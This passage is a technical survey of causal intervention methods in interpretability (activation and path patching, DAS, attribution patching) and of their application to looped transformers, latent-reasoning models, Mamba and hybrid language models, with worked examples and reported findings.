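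A rotation cannot isolate every variable that a network might encode. Suppose a vector's direction encodes which item the network is storing, and its length encodes how many copies there are. Rotations preserve length, so no choice of axes puts the count in its own coordinates, and swapping any proper subset of coordinates will generally disturb both the count and the item. Researchers have since found small recurrent networks on which DAS fails because of a similar encoding.

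Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worry that the linear hypothesis is too restrictive, and their theory allows any invertible translation of the activations, including nonlinear ones. Geiger, Wu and colleagues expected that linear maps would usually be enough, since the connections inside networks are linear, and noted that good nonlinear maps are hard to compute. Relaxing the restriction also creates a problem, because a map with no limits on its form can align a network with almost any algorithm.

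### Who supplies the algorithm

DAS automates the search for where a variable is located, but the researcher has to supply the variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", since the researcher proposes an algorithm first and then searches for matching parts of the network. According to Geiger, Wu and colleagues, the researcher needs at least a partial causal graph of the task, with variables that can be swapped, and a way to generate inputs that differ in the values of those variables. Without the algorithm, the researcher can't calculate which output a swap should produce, so the loss has no target.

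Psychologists had already proposed the algorithm that fit best on the equality task. The four candidates on the price task are algorithms a programmer might write after a few minutes' thought. If Alpaca had used another procedure, such as comparing the amounts digit by digit, Boundless DAS would have given all four mediocre scores without suggesting what to try next.

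## Are a computational graph and access to activations all these methods need?

A computational graph and access to activations are almost enough for a single patch, but the other methods need more. Apart from the algorithm that DAS tests, everything all the methods need has to come from the network and the software that runs it.

| Method | What the network and its software must offer |
|---|---|
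| Activation patching | Activations that a researcher can read and overwrite, and sites that correspond between two runs |
| Path patching | The same, plus a way to change what one component receives from another without changing what the rest receive |
| DAS | The same as activation patching, plus gradients from the output back to the site |
| Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch without running it | Stored activations from two runs, plus gradients from the output back to every site of interest |

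Basic patching makes few assumptions about the network. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) requires only that the network compute its activations in topological order, with each node computed after all the nodes it depends on. Any network that finishes running on a given input has such an order, including a recurrent one. The researcher also needs the weights, so outsiders cannot patch a model that a company offers only through an interface that returns text.

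### Finding sites that correspond

Matching sites are easy to find on the hierarchical equality task because every input has four objects in fixed slots. They are harder to find in text. Researchers usually use prompts that line up token by token, which restricts the sentences they can study. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest matching positions by meaning instead of number, for instance "the second mention of the subject", but leave this to future work.

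When a model writes long answers, there may be no second prompt of the right length to patch from. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) instead pads the prompt with blank tokens until it is as long as the model's response, runs the model on this padded text, and patches the resulting activations into the run on the response. The padded run serves as a baseline in which the model has written nothing.

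Written reasoning is harder still, because its steps fall on different tokens in every run. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches the attention heads at every token of the reasoning, then averages the results over tokens with the same broad part of speech, because results for single tokens depended heavily on the particular word and were too noisy. With the averages, though, researchers can no longer tell which step of the reasoning mattered. The amount of computation also grows in proportion to the length of the text.

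### Isolating what one component sends to another

Patching an activation affects every later component that uses it. Suppose layer 1 feeds layers 2 and 3, and layer 2 also feeds layer 3. A patch at layer 1 reaches layer 3 by two routes, and the result doesn't show which mattered. Path patching tests one route at a time. To test the direct route, the researcher gives layer 3 the patched output of layer 1 while layer 2 still receives the original.

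In a network with a residual stream, this takes one subtraction and one addition, because each earlier layer's output is one term of the sum that a layer reads. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso write the patch on the edge from layer i to layer j as

patched inputⱼ = inputⱼ − outputᵢ + corrupted outputᵢ

For example, let the starting vector at some position be (1, 0). Layer 1 adds (2, 1) and layer 2 adds (0, 3), so layer 3 receives (3, 4). In the corrupted run, layer 1 adds (−1, 1) instead. The patched input to layer 3 is (3, 4) − (2, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 4). Layer 2 still contributes the (0, 3) that it computed from layer 1's original output. Any change in the answer therefore comes from what layer 3 received directly from layer 1.

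The patch has to go into a copy of the stream, because overwriting the stream in place would change the input to every later layer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore clone each layer's input before changing it. They also take outputᵢ from the current run, so the subtraction removes what layer i actually added, even if other patches have altered that output.

The contributions add up, but their effects may not, because each layer normalises its input and applies nonlinear functions to it. Patching two edges together can therefore have a different effect from the sum of the effects of patching each alone.

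Path patching still makes sense without an additive stream, but it takes more work. Inside a Mamba layer, the gate multiplies the output of the recurrence. Changing the gate from 2 to 5 raises the product from 6 to 15 if the recurrence outputs 3, but has no effect if it outputs 0. Because the gate has no separate contribution to subtract, the researcher has to swap its value and recompute the product. In a plain stack of layers with no residual stream, layer 3 reads only layer 2's output, so there is no direct path from layer 1 to layer 3 to isolate.

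Some recent transformers also depart from the plain sum. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studies four language models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Two of them, Ouro and Huginn, normalise the residual stream itself, whereas the usual design normalises only the copy that each layer reads. Each normalisation rescales what earlier layers have added, so the receiver's input no longer contains the sender's output unchanged, and the formula above doesn't hold as written. A researcher could record the scaling factors during a run and apply them to the sender's output, but the result would be approximate because the patch would change the factors too.

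### Gradients

To train the rotation in DAS, the derivative of the loss has to pass back through every operation between the output and the site. Attribution patching uses the same kind of derivative to estimate the effect of a patch:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the metric

If an activation is 2 in the clean run and 5 in the corrupted run, and the metric rises by 0.1 for each unit of that activation, attribution patching estimates that patching the corrupted value into the clean run raises the metric by 0.3. One backward pass gives the gradient at every site, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for each. Several automated searches for circuits use attribution patching for this reason.

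Gradients don't carry useful information through discrete steps, such as a language model choosing a word and then reading it back. A small change in an activation usually leaves the chosen word the same, though a slightly larger one may switch it, so the gradient through that choice is zero almost everywhere. Ordinary patching still works because it only needs to run the model forward. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes experiments that patch one component, let the model write up to 4,096 tokens, and count how often the patch restores the original outcome.

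### The graph is a choice

A network can be represented by many different computational graphs. The nodes for GPT-2 small can be its 12 blocks, its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, or smaller units such as the 36,864 neurons in its MLPs. A researcher can also divide each activation vector into subspaces, as DAS does, in infinitely many ways. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's Mamba model has 48 layers. With a node for each layer, the token embedding and the final output, and an edge from each node to every later one, its graph has 1,225 edges. If the researcher also separates token positions, a 15-token prompt gives 18,375 edges.

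The choice of graph determines what an experiment can find. Patching a whole block can show that the block matters, but not which of its heads are responsible. With a finer graph, an experiment can miss a variable that is spread across several nodes, as single-neuron swaps did in the two-neuron network of the previous section.

The same difficulty arises with layers. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that patching one layer at a time in LLaMA-2 13B, a transformer language model, had an average effect of about zero at every depth and for every category of question. Many layers may share the computation, or the computation may be local and the experiment may have failed to detect it. According to the paper, telling these apart would require patches over several consecutive layers, patches on chosen subspaces, and resampled activations.

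The software used to run a network also affects which interventions are possible. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, then uses those weights to add up value vectors. Many recent transformers save memory by letting several heads share one set of keys and values, so a shared key is a single node that several heads read. TransformerLens, a library that reimplements transformers for interpretability research, gives each head its own copy of the matrices that produce keys and values. The network's output is the same, but a researcher can now patch one head's keys without affecting the other heads that would share them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes this complication and avoids it by patching the output of each head, which the heads do not share.

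### Getting at the values in practice

Researchers can use a node only if the program exposes its value. In PyTorch, the usual tool is a hook, a function that runs when a module finishes and can replace the module's output. The patching experiments in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* use only hooks, placed on the attention output, the MLP output and the output of the whole block in every layer. This works on any model with the same module layout as the Llama family, without rewriting the model's code.

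A hook on a module gives access only to what enters and leaves that module, so the available sites depend on how a programmer divided up the code, often without interpretability in mind. Fast code tends to offer fewer sites, because developers often fuse several steps into one kernel, a routine that runs on a graphics processor, to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. The optimised code for Mamba fuses the recurrence into a kernel that takes in the inputs x for a whole text and returns the outputs y, so hooks cannot read the states h. Fused attention kernels make the attention weights inaccessible in the same way.

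Researchers solve this by reimplementing the model with the steps kept separate. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used MambaLens, a library that provides named hook points for the values within a layer, including the input, the values before and after the convolution, the input to the recurrence, the gate branch, the state at each token position and the final output. Exposing the state means computing the recurrence one token at a time, which loses much of the fused kernel's speed. The new code must also give the same outputs as the original, or the experiments will be on a different network. The libraries pyvene and NNsight attach to a model's existing modules, so researchers don't have to rewrite the model, but they can generally intervene only at the existing module boundaries.

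Hooks can also interfere with each other. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* describes a patching hook and a hook already collecting activations from the same layers that triggered each other. The program either exceeded its recursion limit or silently produced undefined numbers. The silent failure is more dangerous because the experiment keeps running.

These obstacles can be overcome in principle, but someone has to do the work for each new architecture before running the first patching experiment. An unfamiliar design will probably be released as code optimized for speed, without a tool like MambaLens for accessing its activations.

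### Looped transformers: sites that need a loop index

A looped transformer sends its residual stream through the same stack of layers several times. This adds computation without adding weights, and designers hope it will encourage the network to learn step-by-step procedures. Writing out each pass separately gives a computational graph with no cycles. Blayney and colleagues call each execution of a layer a virtual layer, so two layers repeated eight times make 16 virtual layers.

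When a network loops through the same layers eight times, it computes "the output of layer 2 at the last word" eight times, so the researcher has to specify the loop number as well as the layer and position. A simple hook on the shared layer runs on every pass, and the patch overwrites all eight outputs unless the researcher counts the passes.

The loop number alone doesn't determine which step of an algorithm the network is carrying out. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small looped transformers to walk around a cycle of 16 nodes. Given the edges in shuffled order, a starting node and a number of hops, the model must predict which node lies that many hops further on. Models with enough loops mostly took about one hop per loop, while a model with only four loops for eight hops took several hops per loop. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected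 Computations*, found that a single trained model's intermediate predictions moved forward mainly one node per loop on one walk and mainly two on another.

Sesodia and colleagues then patched a model with four layers and eight loops. The base and source prompts had the same cycle but different starting nodes. After a chosen loop, they copied the source's activations into the base run at the position just before the answer and at the first digit of the answer, then let the remaining loops run. In their illustration, a walk from node 3 should end at node 9. When they replace its state after the second loop with that of a walk from node 0, the model finishes the walk from node 0 and answers 7.

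When the patch came after the second loop, the model gave the source's answer to every six-hop question in two of three training runs. In the third run, this happened only when the patch came after the sixth loop, so the right patching site differed between networks with the same design and training procedure. An untrained network gave neither answer.

A harder version of the test, in which the source prompt had the same starting node but a different cycle, was much less successful. If the copied state held only the current node, the model should have completed the walk on the base prompt's cycle. It did so in one of five training runs, and in none for a model with two layers and 16 loops. In the other runs, the copied vectors probably held more than the current node, or held it in a form that only worked with the source's cycle.

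#### Matching the loop as well as the position

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, show that a patch can fail because it comes from the wrong loop, even if it carries the right information. They trained looped transformers with three shared layers to follow chains of relations between entities, on inputs of up to 11 hops. In one design, the entity reached after each hop becomes readable at the position of the relation that led to it.

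They tested this on 64 questions of 14 hops, using a source prompt with a different starting entity and the same relations. The task's rules determine what every later entity should become after patching. Patching position 5 produced the predicted entity at position 6 in 90.6% of cases and the predicted final answer in 73.4%. Patching position 12, beyond the length of any chain in training, produced the predicted next entity in 56.25% of cases.

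Next they copied the activations for the second entity in a chain to later positions, to see whether the model would apply the next relation to it. Activations from a loop that had just computed the entity gave the next hop a score of 0.650. After further loops had processed the same activations, the score fell to 0.038, although a direct readout still identified the entity 96.9% of the time. Adding one fixed direction to the older vector restored the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from the newer vector reduced the score to 0.031. The activations evidently encode both a value and whether it is ready for use. Copying activations between runs therefore requires matching the loop as well as the position. A researcher who ignored the loop could conclude that a site is irrelevant when the copied state was merely out of date.

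The other design keeps the current entity at a fixed marker at the end of the prompt, which allowed Liang and colleagues to patch between prompts of different lengths. With a 30-token prompt, the model gave the correct next entity for only 5.5% of hops 12 to 19. Copying in the marker's state from the same loop of a run on the first 20 tokens raised this to 83.6%. The two markers are at different positions but have the same role, so matching sites by role worked here.

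#### Splitting an attention head in two

Wu, Hu and Zhang asked why the same weights do different things on different loops. They froze a looped model that walks around graphs and trained a linear layer to alter the state entering one extra loop. On graphs not used to train either the model or the layer, one version of the layer made the model advance one node in 99.6% of cases, and another made it advance two nodes in 98.2%. Training the layer, like training the rotation in DAS, uses gradients that pass through the frozen network.

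To find out how the altered state has this effect, they treated each attention head as two nodes, the attention weights and the values they combine. Suppose the base run is at node A and has the edges A→B and C→E, while the source run is at node C and has the edge C→D. Copying only the attention weights from the source run should make the base run look up the record for C in its own graph and answer E. Copying the head's whole output should make the base run answer D, which the source run has already looked up.

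The team tested both predictions on the graph models and on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model that they had lightly fine-tuned to track a letter passing between people. Copying the weights gave E in 77.8% of cases for the graph models and 71.1% for Ouro. Copying the output gave D in 80.9% and 93.8% of cases, respectively. So the same head supports two different conclusions, depending on whether the researcher copies its weights or its output.

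Copying the attention weights between runs that were about to take one step and runs that were about to take two also switched the answer. Two-step answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9% in one direction, and one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5% in the other. The state entering a loop thus sets the attention weights, which then determine whether the model takes one step or two. The team chose the three graph models because their intermediate predictions moved sometimes by one step and sometimes by two, so these models are not a random sample. The experiment also requires attention weights to be a separate node in the computational graph, as they are in transformers but not in networks generally.

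#### Loops that settle down

Looping can also make a null result hard to interpret. Blayney and colleagues found that three of their four language models settled quickly, with each layer producing nearly the same activations on every later pass, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. The models that settled also receive the original input again on every pass. If that input determines where the model settles, later loops may pull a patched state back to where it would have been without the patch. The output would then barely change even if the patched site normally mattered.

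### Models that reason in vectors instead of words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of that text with vectors, called latent thoughts. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a span of positions that correspond to no words, which the model fills one after another. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains two designs, Coconut and CODI. Coconut feeds the model's final internal vector back in as its next input instead of using it to pick a word. CODI trains a model to match the internal activations of a version that writes its reasoning out.

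Each thought has a position and passes through every layer, so the graph still has well-defined sites. But a thought's position holds no word to swap, so the researcher has to corrupt the prompt and let the model compute different thoughts from it. Because each thought feeds the next, patching an early thought can alter all the later ones.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, patched a three-layer CODI model on a small arithmetic task. The input is three numbers, and the model computes two steps modulo 50:

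s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1

s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13 and the answer is 66 modulo 50, which is 16. The model has six latent thoughts in which to compute this.

When the researchers corrupted x₂, restoring the residual stream at the marker just before the first thought recovered up to 100% of the lost accuracy. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80% and the second about 70% in the earlier layers, while restoring later thoughts recovered nothing. When they corrupted x₃, restoring the latent thoughts recovered nothing, but restoring the residual stream after the second layer, at the marker just before the answer, recovered 100%. The model seems to compute s₂ early in its latent span and take x₃ directly from the prompt at the end.

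The zeros for the later thoughts are weaker evidence than they seem. Liang and Pan could read s₂ from all six thoughts. When only the fifth is restored, the first four are still corrupted, and the answer position can read those too. As with the redundant components in the toy circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda, restoring one copy of a value may have little effect while the other copies are still corrupted.

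Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared Coconut and CODI with controls, all trained from GPT-2 small. One control replaced Coconut's latent thoughts with learned filler tokens, so nothing fed back from one to the next. The researchers paired each prompt with another that has a different answer and ran a normal patching sweep, treating the latent thoughts as positions. Because the answers were several tokens long, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean output, averaged over the generated text after any fixed opening such as "The answer is:".

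On a task about following links in a graph, removing the thoughts only lowered Coconut's accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8%. Patching the prompt recovered a great deal, but patching the thoughts recovered nothing. Aswal and colleagues then used gradients to find the directions within each thought that most affected the loss. Multiplying the part of each thought along those directions by large factors, up to 100, flipped Coconut's answers significantly more often than doing the same along random directions. The thoughts can therefore influence the answer on this task, but factors that large push the activations far from their usual values, so the test reveals little about what the thoughts normally do.

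On school arithmetic problems, removing the thoughts cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. Patching any single thought recovered only a little. Patching all of them together recovered more than any other patch tested, at every layer in both models, so a sweep of one site at a time would have missed most of the effect. In the later layers, the joint patch was also the strongest in the control with filler tokens, so a large effect at the thought positions does not by itself show that the thoughts are useful because they are fed back into the model.

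## What happened when researchers tried these methods on Mamba and hybrid models?

Researchers developed activation patching, path patching and DAS mostly on transformers, before Mamba came out at the end of 2023, so applying these methods to Mamba tests whether they transfer to a different architecture. Three teams made first attempts in 2024, on models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Later work studied Mamba-2, a revised design, and hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers.

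### Factual recall in Mamba-2.8b

Sharma and colleagues studied where Mamba-2.8b recalls facts, such as which sport Michael Jordan played. They replaced the subject with another, such as Pelé, and averaged the indirect effect over 400 facts of six kinds, including capital cities and company headquarters. They ran the same experiment on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

In both models, the residual stream mattered at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers and at the prompt's last token in the later layers. Mamba switched abruptly between the two at about layer 46. Restoring the subject's last token had a strong effect up to that layer and almost none after it, while restoring the prompt's last token fully recovered the answer from then on. Restoring the prompt's last token at the final layer recovers the answer in any model, so the match at the subject's last token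 is the informative one.

Mamba matched transformers less closely inside the layers. In transformers, MLP outputs matter at the early site and attention outputs at the late one, and many researchers infer that MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and attention heads later carry the answer to the end of the prompt. Mamba's recurrent output behaved like attention, with strong effects only at the late site. No component behaved like an MLP. The gate had more effect at the early site than at the late one, but very little at either, and the output of the whole block had strong effects at both.

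To find out which components mattered at the early site, Sharma and colleagues restored the residual stream there while holding one component at its corrupted values in every layer. Before about layer 28, holding any component reduced the effect of the restoration. Holding the block output reduced it most, followed by the gate and then the recurrent output. The block output would be expected to come first because it contains the other two. They also subtracted the separate effects of the gate and the recurrence from the effect of the block output, and attributed what remained at the early site to the matrix that projects the block's output back to the residual stream.

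Another possible explanation is that the gate multiplies the recurrent output. Suppose both values are 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Restoring either one raises the product from 1 to 3, and restoring both raises it to 9. The separate gains add up to 4 and the joint gain is 8, so half of the joint gain is left over even without any special effect from the matrix. Subtracting the separate gains is therefore less safe inside a Mamba layer than for components that add to a residual stream, where it is reasonable.

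Sharma and colleagues also checked the patching results by editing Mamba's weights. They used rank-one model editing (ROME), which was introduced in the GPT-2 study that popularised noise as a corruption. ROME makes a small change to one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. In transformers it edits a matrix in an MLP. Mamba has no MLP, so they tried three matrices in each block, the ones that feed the recurrence, feed the gate and produce the block's output. They scored 2,000 edits on whether the answer changed, whether the new answer held when the prompt was rephrased, and whether neighbouring facts stayed intact. Edits to any of the three matrices did well over a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix did best. Scores for the gate and output matrices fell after about layer 43, close to where the early site ends. This agrees with the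 patching results but adds only modest support, because earlier work on transformers had found that the best place to edit is not always the place that patching identifies.

They also tested how linear the recall is, which matters for DAS. For each relation, they replaced the model's computation from the subject's vector to the answer with a linear map plus a constant, estimated from five examples. The map got more than half of the facts right for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba, a recurrent model, and 11 of 26 in Pythia, a transformer. Linear structure was about equally common in the two models, and in both it varied by relation.

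### Cutting the connection between two tokens

Attention knockout was harder to transfer. In a transformer, researchers can stop information from passing between two chosen tokens by setting the attention score that links them to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. Mamba has no such score. But once the model has computed Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ, its recurrence is linear, so one can calculate exactly what the recurrence's input at token k contributes to its output at a later token q:

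contribution = C_q × (A_q × … × A_{k+1}) × B_k x_k

Subtracting this amount should cut the connection, but when Sharma and colleagues tried it, Mamba-2.8b could often still use information from token k in copying and recall tasks. This happens because the convolution has already spread information about token k into x_{k+1}, x_{k+2} and x_{k+3}. Removing those traces exactly is difficult because a nonlinear function follows the convolution.

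The researchers settled for a cruder intervention. They replaced token k's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens, which hides the token from all later positions in that layer. They tested 700 facts, intervening on ten neighbouring layers at a time. Hiding the words that specify the relation, such as "professionally played", in the early-to-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Hiding the subject also lowered this probability in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48, where the model apparently moves the fact towards the end of the prompt. This resembles the information flow others had found in GPT models. However, the intervention hides a token from every later position, so it can't show that the information goes straight to the last one.

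Sharma and colleagues answered their question about transfer with a qualified "yes", because patching the residual stream worked almost unchanged but cutting individual paths did not. They also speculated that the task produces the early site, whatever the architecture. A model that reads from left to right cannot recognise a subject until it reaches the subject's last token, so that token is a natural place to look up facts about the subject.

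A year later, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapted attention knockout to Mamba and Mamba-2. Some of the patterns they traced appeared in every Mamba and transformer model they examined, while others differed between the two architectures. This only partly fits the speculation, since a purely task-driven pattern should not vary with architecture.

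### Names in layer 39

Finding a whole circuit is harder than locating a fact. In 2024, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tried to find the circuit for indirect object identification in Mamba-370m, the smallest Mamba model that did the task well. Its accuracy was about 96%. Their prompts name three friends, say that two of them gave something away, and leave the model to name the third. They avoided prompts with two names because those made the task so easy that the results were misleading.

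Patching each layer's input at each position and deleting each layer's output both pointed to layers 0 and 39 as important. To find the layers that move information between tokens, the researchers corrupted the input to the convolution in every layer, which stops the layers from moving information specific to the clean prompt between tokens. They then restored one layer at a time, always the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layer 15 also appeared in every final set. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, which suggests that it mostly works on each token separately.

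In layer 39, the similarity between what each token wrote to the state and the state's later contents suggested that the layer stored each name one token late. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have caused the delay. The convolution has separate weights for each position it looks back to, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the slice for each position individually. The effect came from the slice that looks back one token, at the position just after the name. Layer 39's convolution therefore shifts names forward by one position before they enter the layer's state.

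They could also change which name the activations represented. At the input to layer 39's recurrence, they computed an average activation for each name at each of the five positions where a name occurs. When they subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name, the model switched to the intended answer more than 95% of the time. This works only if the model represents names roughly as directions that can be added and removed, so it supports the linear representation hypothesis at this site without requiring a trained rotation.

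Averages from the first three places were interchangeable, but they worked much worse in the fourth and fifth, where the names are repeats. The model evidently represents a second mention differently from a first. Layer 39's convolution cannot make that distinction alone, because in this model it reaches back only two tokens, so some earlier layer must mark the repeats. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not find out which. The convolution's remaining slice is always zero, which they attribute to a probable bug in Mamba's training code.

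Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then automated the search. They scored every edge with attribution patching and kept the fewest edges that gave 85% accuracy. Next they split each layer into its convolution slices, recurrence and gate branch, and pruned the graph with ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one by one with real patches. The resulting circuit was 88% accurate on held-out prompts and again included the shift in layer 39. But the graph only shows which names reach which layers. They could interpret layer 39 because they had already studied it by hand. They had no such account of layer 15, or of the layers after 39 that turn the result into an answer, although the search had marked some of them as important.

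### Induction and the off-by-one motif

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the internals of Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with those of Mamba-130m. They first compared the models' features, before intervening on either model. To find these features, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. They trained one with 24,576 features for each layer of each model, then ran both models on a million tokens of text. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely.

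The average best correlation between features across the two architectures was 0.74. For comparison, the average was 0.76 against a second Pythia model trained from a different random start, and 0.81 against a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity across the two architectures.

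The closest matches were mostly simple features that activate on a single word or punctuation mark. More abstract features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Correlation can't show that the two models use a shared feature in the same way, so the team then used path patching and studied induction.

An induction prompt contains token A followed by token B, then other text, then A again, so the model should predict B. The researchers corrupted the prompt by replacing the first B with another token. They then patched the recurrent state just before the second A, one layer at a time, with gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. Patching layer 17 of 24 lowered B's logit by 8.1 to 10.2. Patching layer 20 had a smaller effect, 0.7 to 2.0, and most other layers had hardly any.

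To see where B enters layer 17's state, they patched the input to that layer's recurrence at each position. Patching it at B changed the logit by at most 0.01, while patching it one token later lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8. Corrupting either A or B in the convolution's inputs had a large effect, so the convolution gathers both tokens at the position after B and writes them into the state together, which lets the second A retrieve B.

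A transformer does the equivalent with two attention heads. One copies information about A to B's position, and the other attends from the second A to B and copies B. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that the two architectures run the same induction algorithm, except that Mamba stores the pair one token late, a difference they call the off-by-one motif. They also saw it on indirect object identification, where the inputs that mattered always came just after a name.

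Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same displacement in layer 39 of a larger Mamba model. The two teams observed it independently, in different models and on different tasks, and neither could explain it. The induction task does not require the displacement, since the convolution at B already covers both A and B. Both models come from the original Mamba family, so the cause could be the architecture or the training. In later work on associative recall, Arora and colleagues also traced Mamba's performance to its short convolutions.

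Researchers had to intervene at sites specific to Mamba to find this shift. A sweep over the residual stream, which works the same way in a transformer, found the early and late sites for facts and the bottleneck at layer 39, but it could not have shown that a convolution moves the information it stores to a different position. Someone used to transformers might have patched the recurrence's input at B itself, seen a change of 0.01, and wrongly concluded that the layer ignores B.

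### Steering Mamba

By 2026, researchers were using such methods to change Mamba's behaviour as well as to explain it. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for places where Mamba-130m compresses information too much. They took layer 20 to be a bottleneck because a statistic describing how a layer distributes its computation over its parameters jumped there.

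The layer had no attention heads to choose from, so Mohan and colleagues built substitutes. From the recurrence they calculated how strongly each token influences later ones, which gives something like a table of attention weights, and used those weights to sum the layer's hidden states into one vector. They then picked out the components of that vector that varied most across a large collection of text. They associate this variation with Mamba's step size, which sets how strongly a new token updates the state. They set each candidate component to zero and kept those whose removal hurt the model's predictions, which left 668 of 768 components.

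The intervention multiplies these activations by a constant while the model runs. The constant was 5 for activations whose removal had lowered performance by more than 2%, and 2 for the others. Both values came from a search on general text. Mamba-130m's score on finding a fact hidden in a long document rose from 84% to 92%, and its score on a question-answering benchmark rose from 66.7% to 76.0%. The average gain across seven models and six benchmarks was 8.27%, without tuning for any particular task.

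The gains show that these activations influence the output and that the model can do better when they are larger. They don't show what the activations encode, because the intervention multiplies a vector by 5 instead of swapping in another, and no algorithm predicts the result. A set that contains 87% of the candidates is also hard to call a bottleneck. As a further check, Mohan and colleagues trained a modified architecture from scratch, and it beat the original on several benchmarks. But they made seven changes at once, so the improvement may not come from removing the bottleneck.

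### Two memories in one model

An attention layer stores the keys and values of every earlier token in the KV cache. A hybrid model has both this cache and a recurrent state, and researchers have asked what it uses each one for.

The simplest approach is to switch off either attention or the recurrent layers. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that in the hybrid model Qwen3.5, removing attention hurt performance more than removing the recurrent layers on questions that require the model to retrieve something from its context. The reverse was true for predicting ordinary text.

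In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) intervened on the stored memories of two hybrid models, Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. They let each model read a context, kept only the KV cache or only the recurrent state, and had it answer. Exact retrieval kept 64% to 98% of its full accuracy with the KV cache alone, but fell to zero with the recurrent state alone. The recurrent state alone preserved the language of the answer 70% to 80% of the time, compared with about 1% for the KV cache alone.

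They also ran an interchange intervention on a whole memory by combining the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. They found that the answer took its value from the KV cache and its language from the recurrent state. For example, suppose one context gives a code as 417 and requires an answer in French, while another gives 902 and requires German. With the KV cache of the first and the recurrent state of the second, the model would answer 417 in German.

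This swap required only that the model have two separate memories. It needed no hypothesis about heads or layers, but it is coarse because it treats each memory as one node.

### Following a computed key

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) traces one piece of information through a hybrid model's layers, using questions that take two steps to answer. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first work out "Alice", a name the question doesn't mention, and then use it as a key to find "garden". The paper examines where in the hybrid this key forms and which components use it.

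They copied the residual stream at the last token of a source prompt into a base prompt, before one layer at a time. In the source, the ball belongs to Alice, and the fact that places her in the office is in row 14 of a list. The base asks about a pen instead. Its 17 facts place Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen (in row 14) and Carol in the hall. The place whose logit rises after the patch shows what the copied vector held:

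| Place that gains | What the copied vector carried |
|---|---|
| Office | The source's finished answer |
| Garden | The key, "Alice", which the base run looked up in its own facts |
| Kitchen | A pointer to row 14 |
| Hall | None of these, so it serves as the reference |

A patch can also raise or lower every place together. The researchers therefore subtracted the reference's change from each of the others:

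key effect = change in logit of "garden" − change in logit of "hall"

The literal prompts used arbitrary codes and numbers, or names and apartment numbers, and each place in the story stands for one of these. Kale and colleagues varied which answer played which role so that a model's preference for one answer would not be mistaken for retrieval. They ran the sweep on five transformers, five hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, and two hybrids that combine both mechanisms within each layer. To qualify, a model had to answer at least 60% of the unpatched prompts correctly. Three other hybrids did not, so the findings apply only to hybrids that can do the task.

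Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA hybrid, shows the pattern most clearly. Of its 52 layers, 28 pass information between tokens, and only four of those use attention. The key effect grew to 1.13 logits at the input to layer 40, the last attention layer. It then fell sharply across that layer, while the effect for the source's finished answer rose sharply. The attention layers accounted for 95% of the rise in the answer effect. In every model, the key effect peaked at the input to the layer that did most of the converting. In every alternating hybrid, attention layers did at least seven-eighths of the converting.

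In all twelve models, a linear readout could still recover the key after the conversion, but the later layers could no longer make much use of it. In hybrids where no attention layer followed, the key effect vanished. Only an intervention can show whether a network can still use the information it contains.

The copied vector contained both the key and a row pointer, and the key had the stronger influence. When the researchers moved Alice to a different place in the base prompt, the model's top choice among seven candidates followed her in 86% of cases in Nemotron-H and in 67% and 71% in two other hybrids, compared with 14% by chance. When the key and the row pointed to different places, the key's place ranked first in only 28% to 39% of cases.

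### What carries the key, and what reads it

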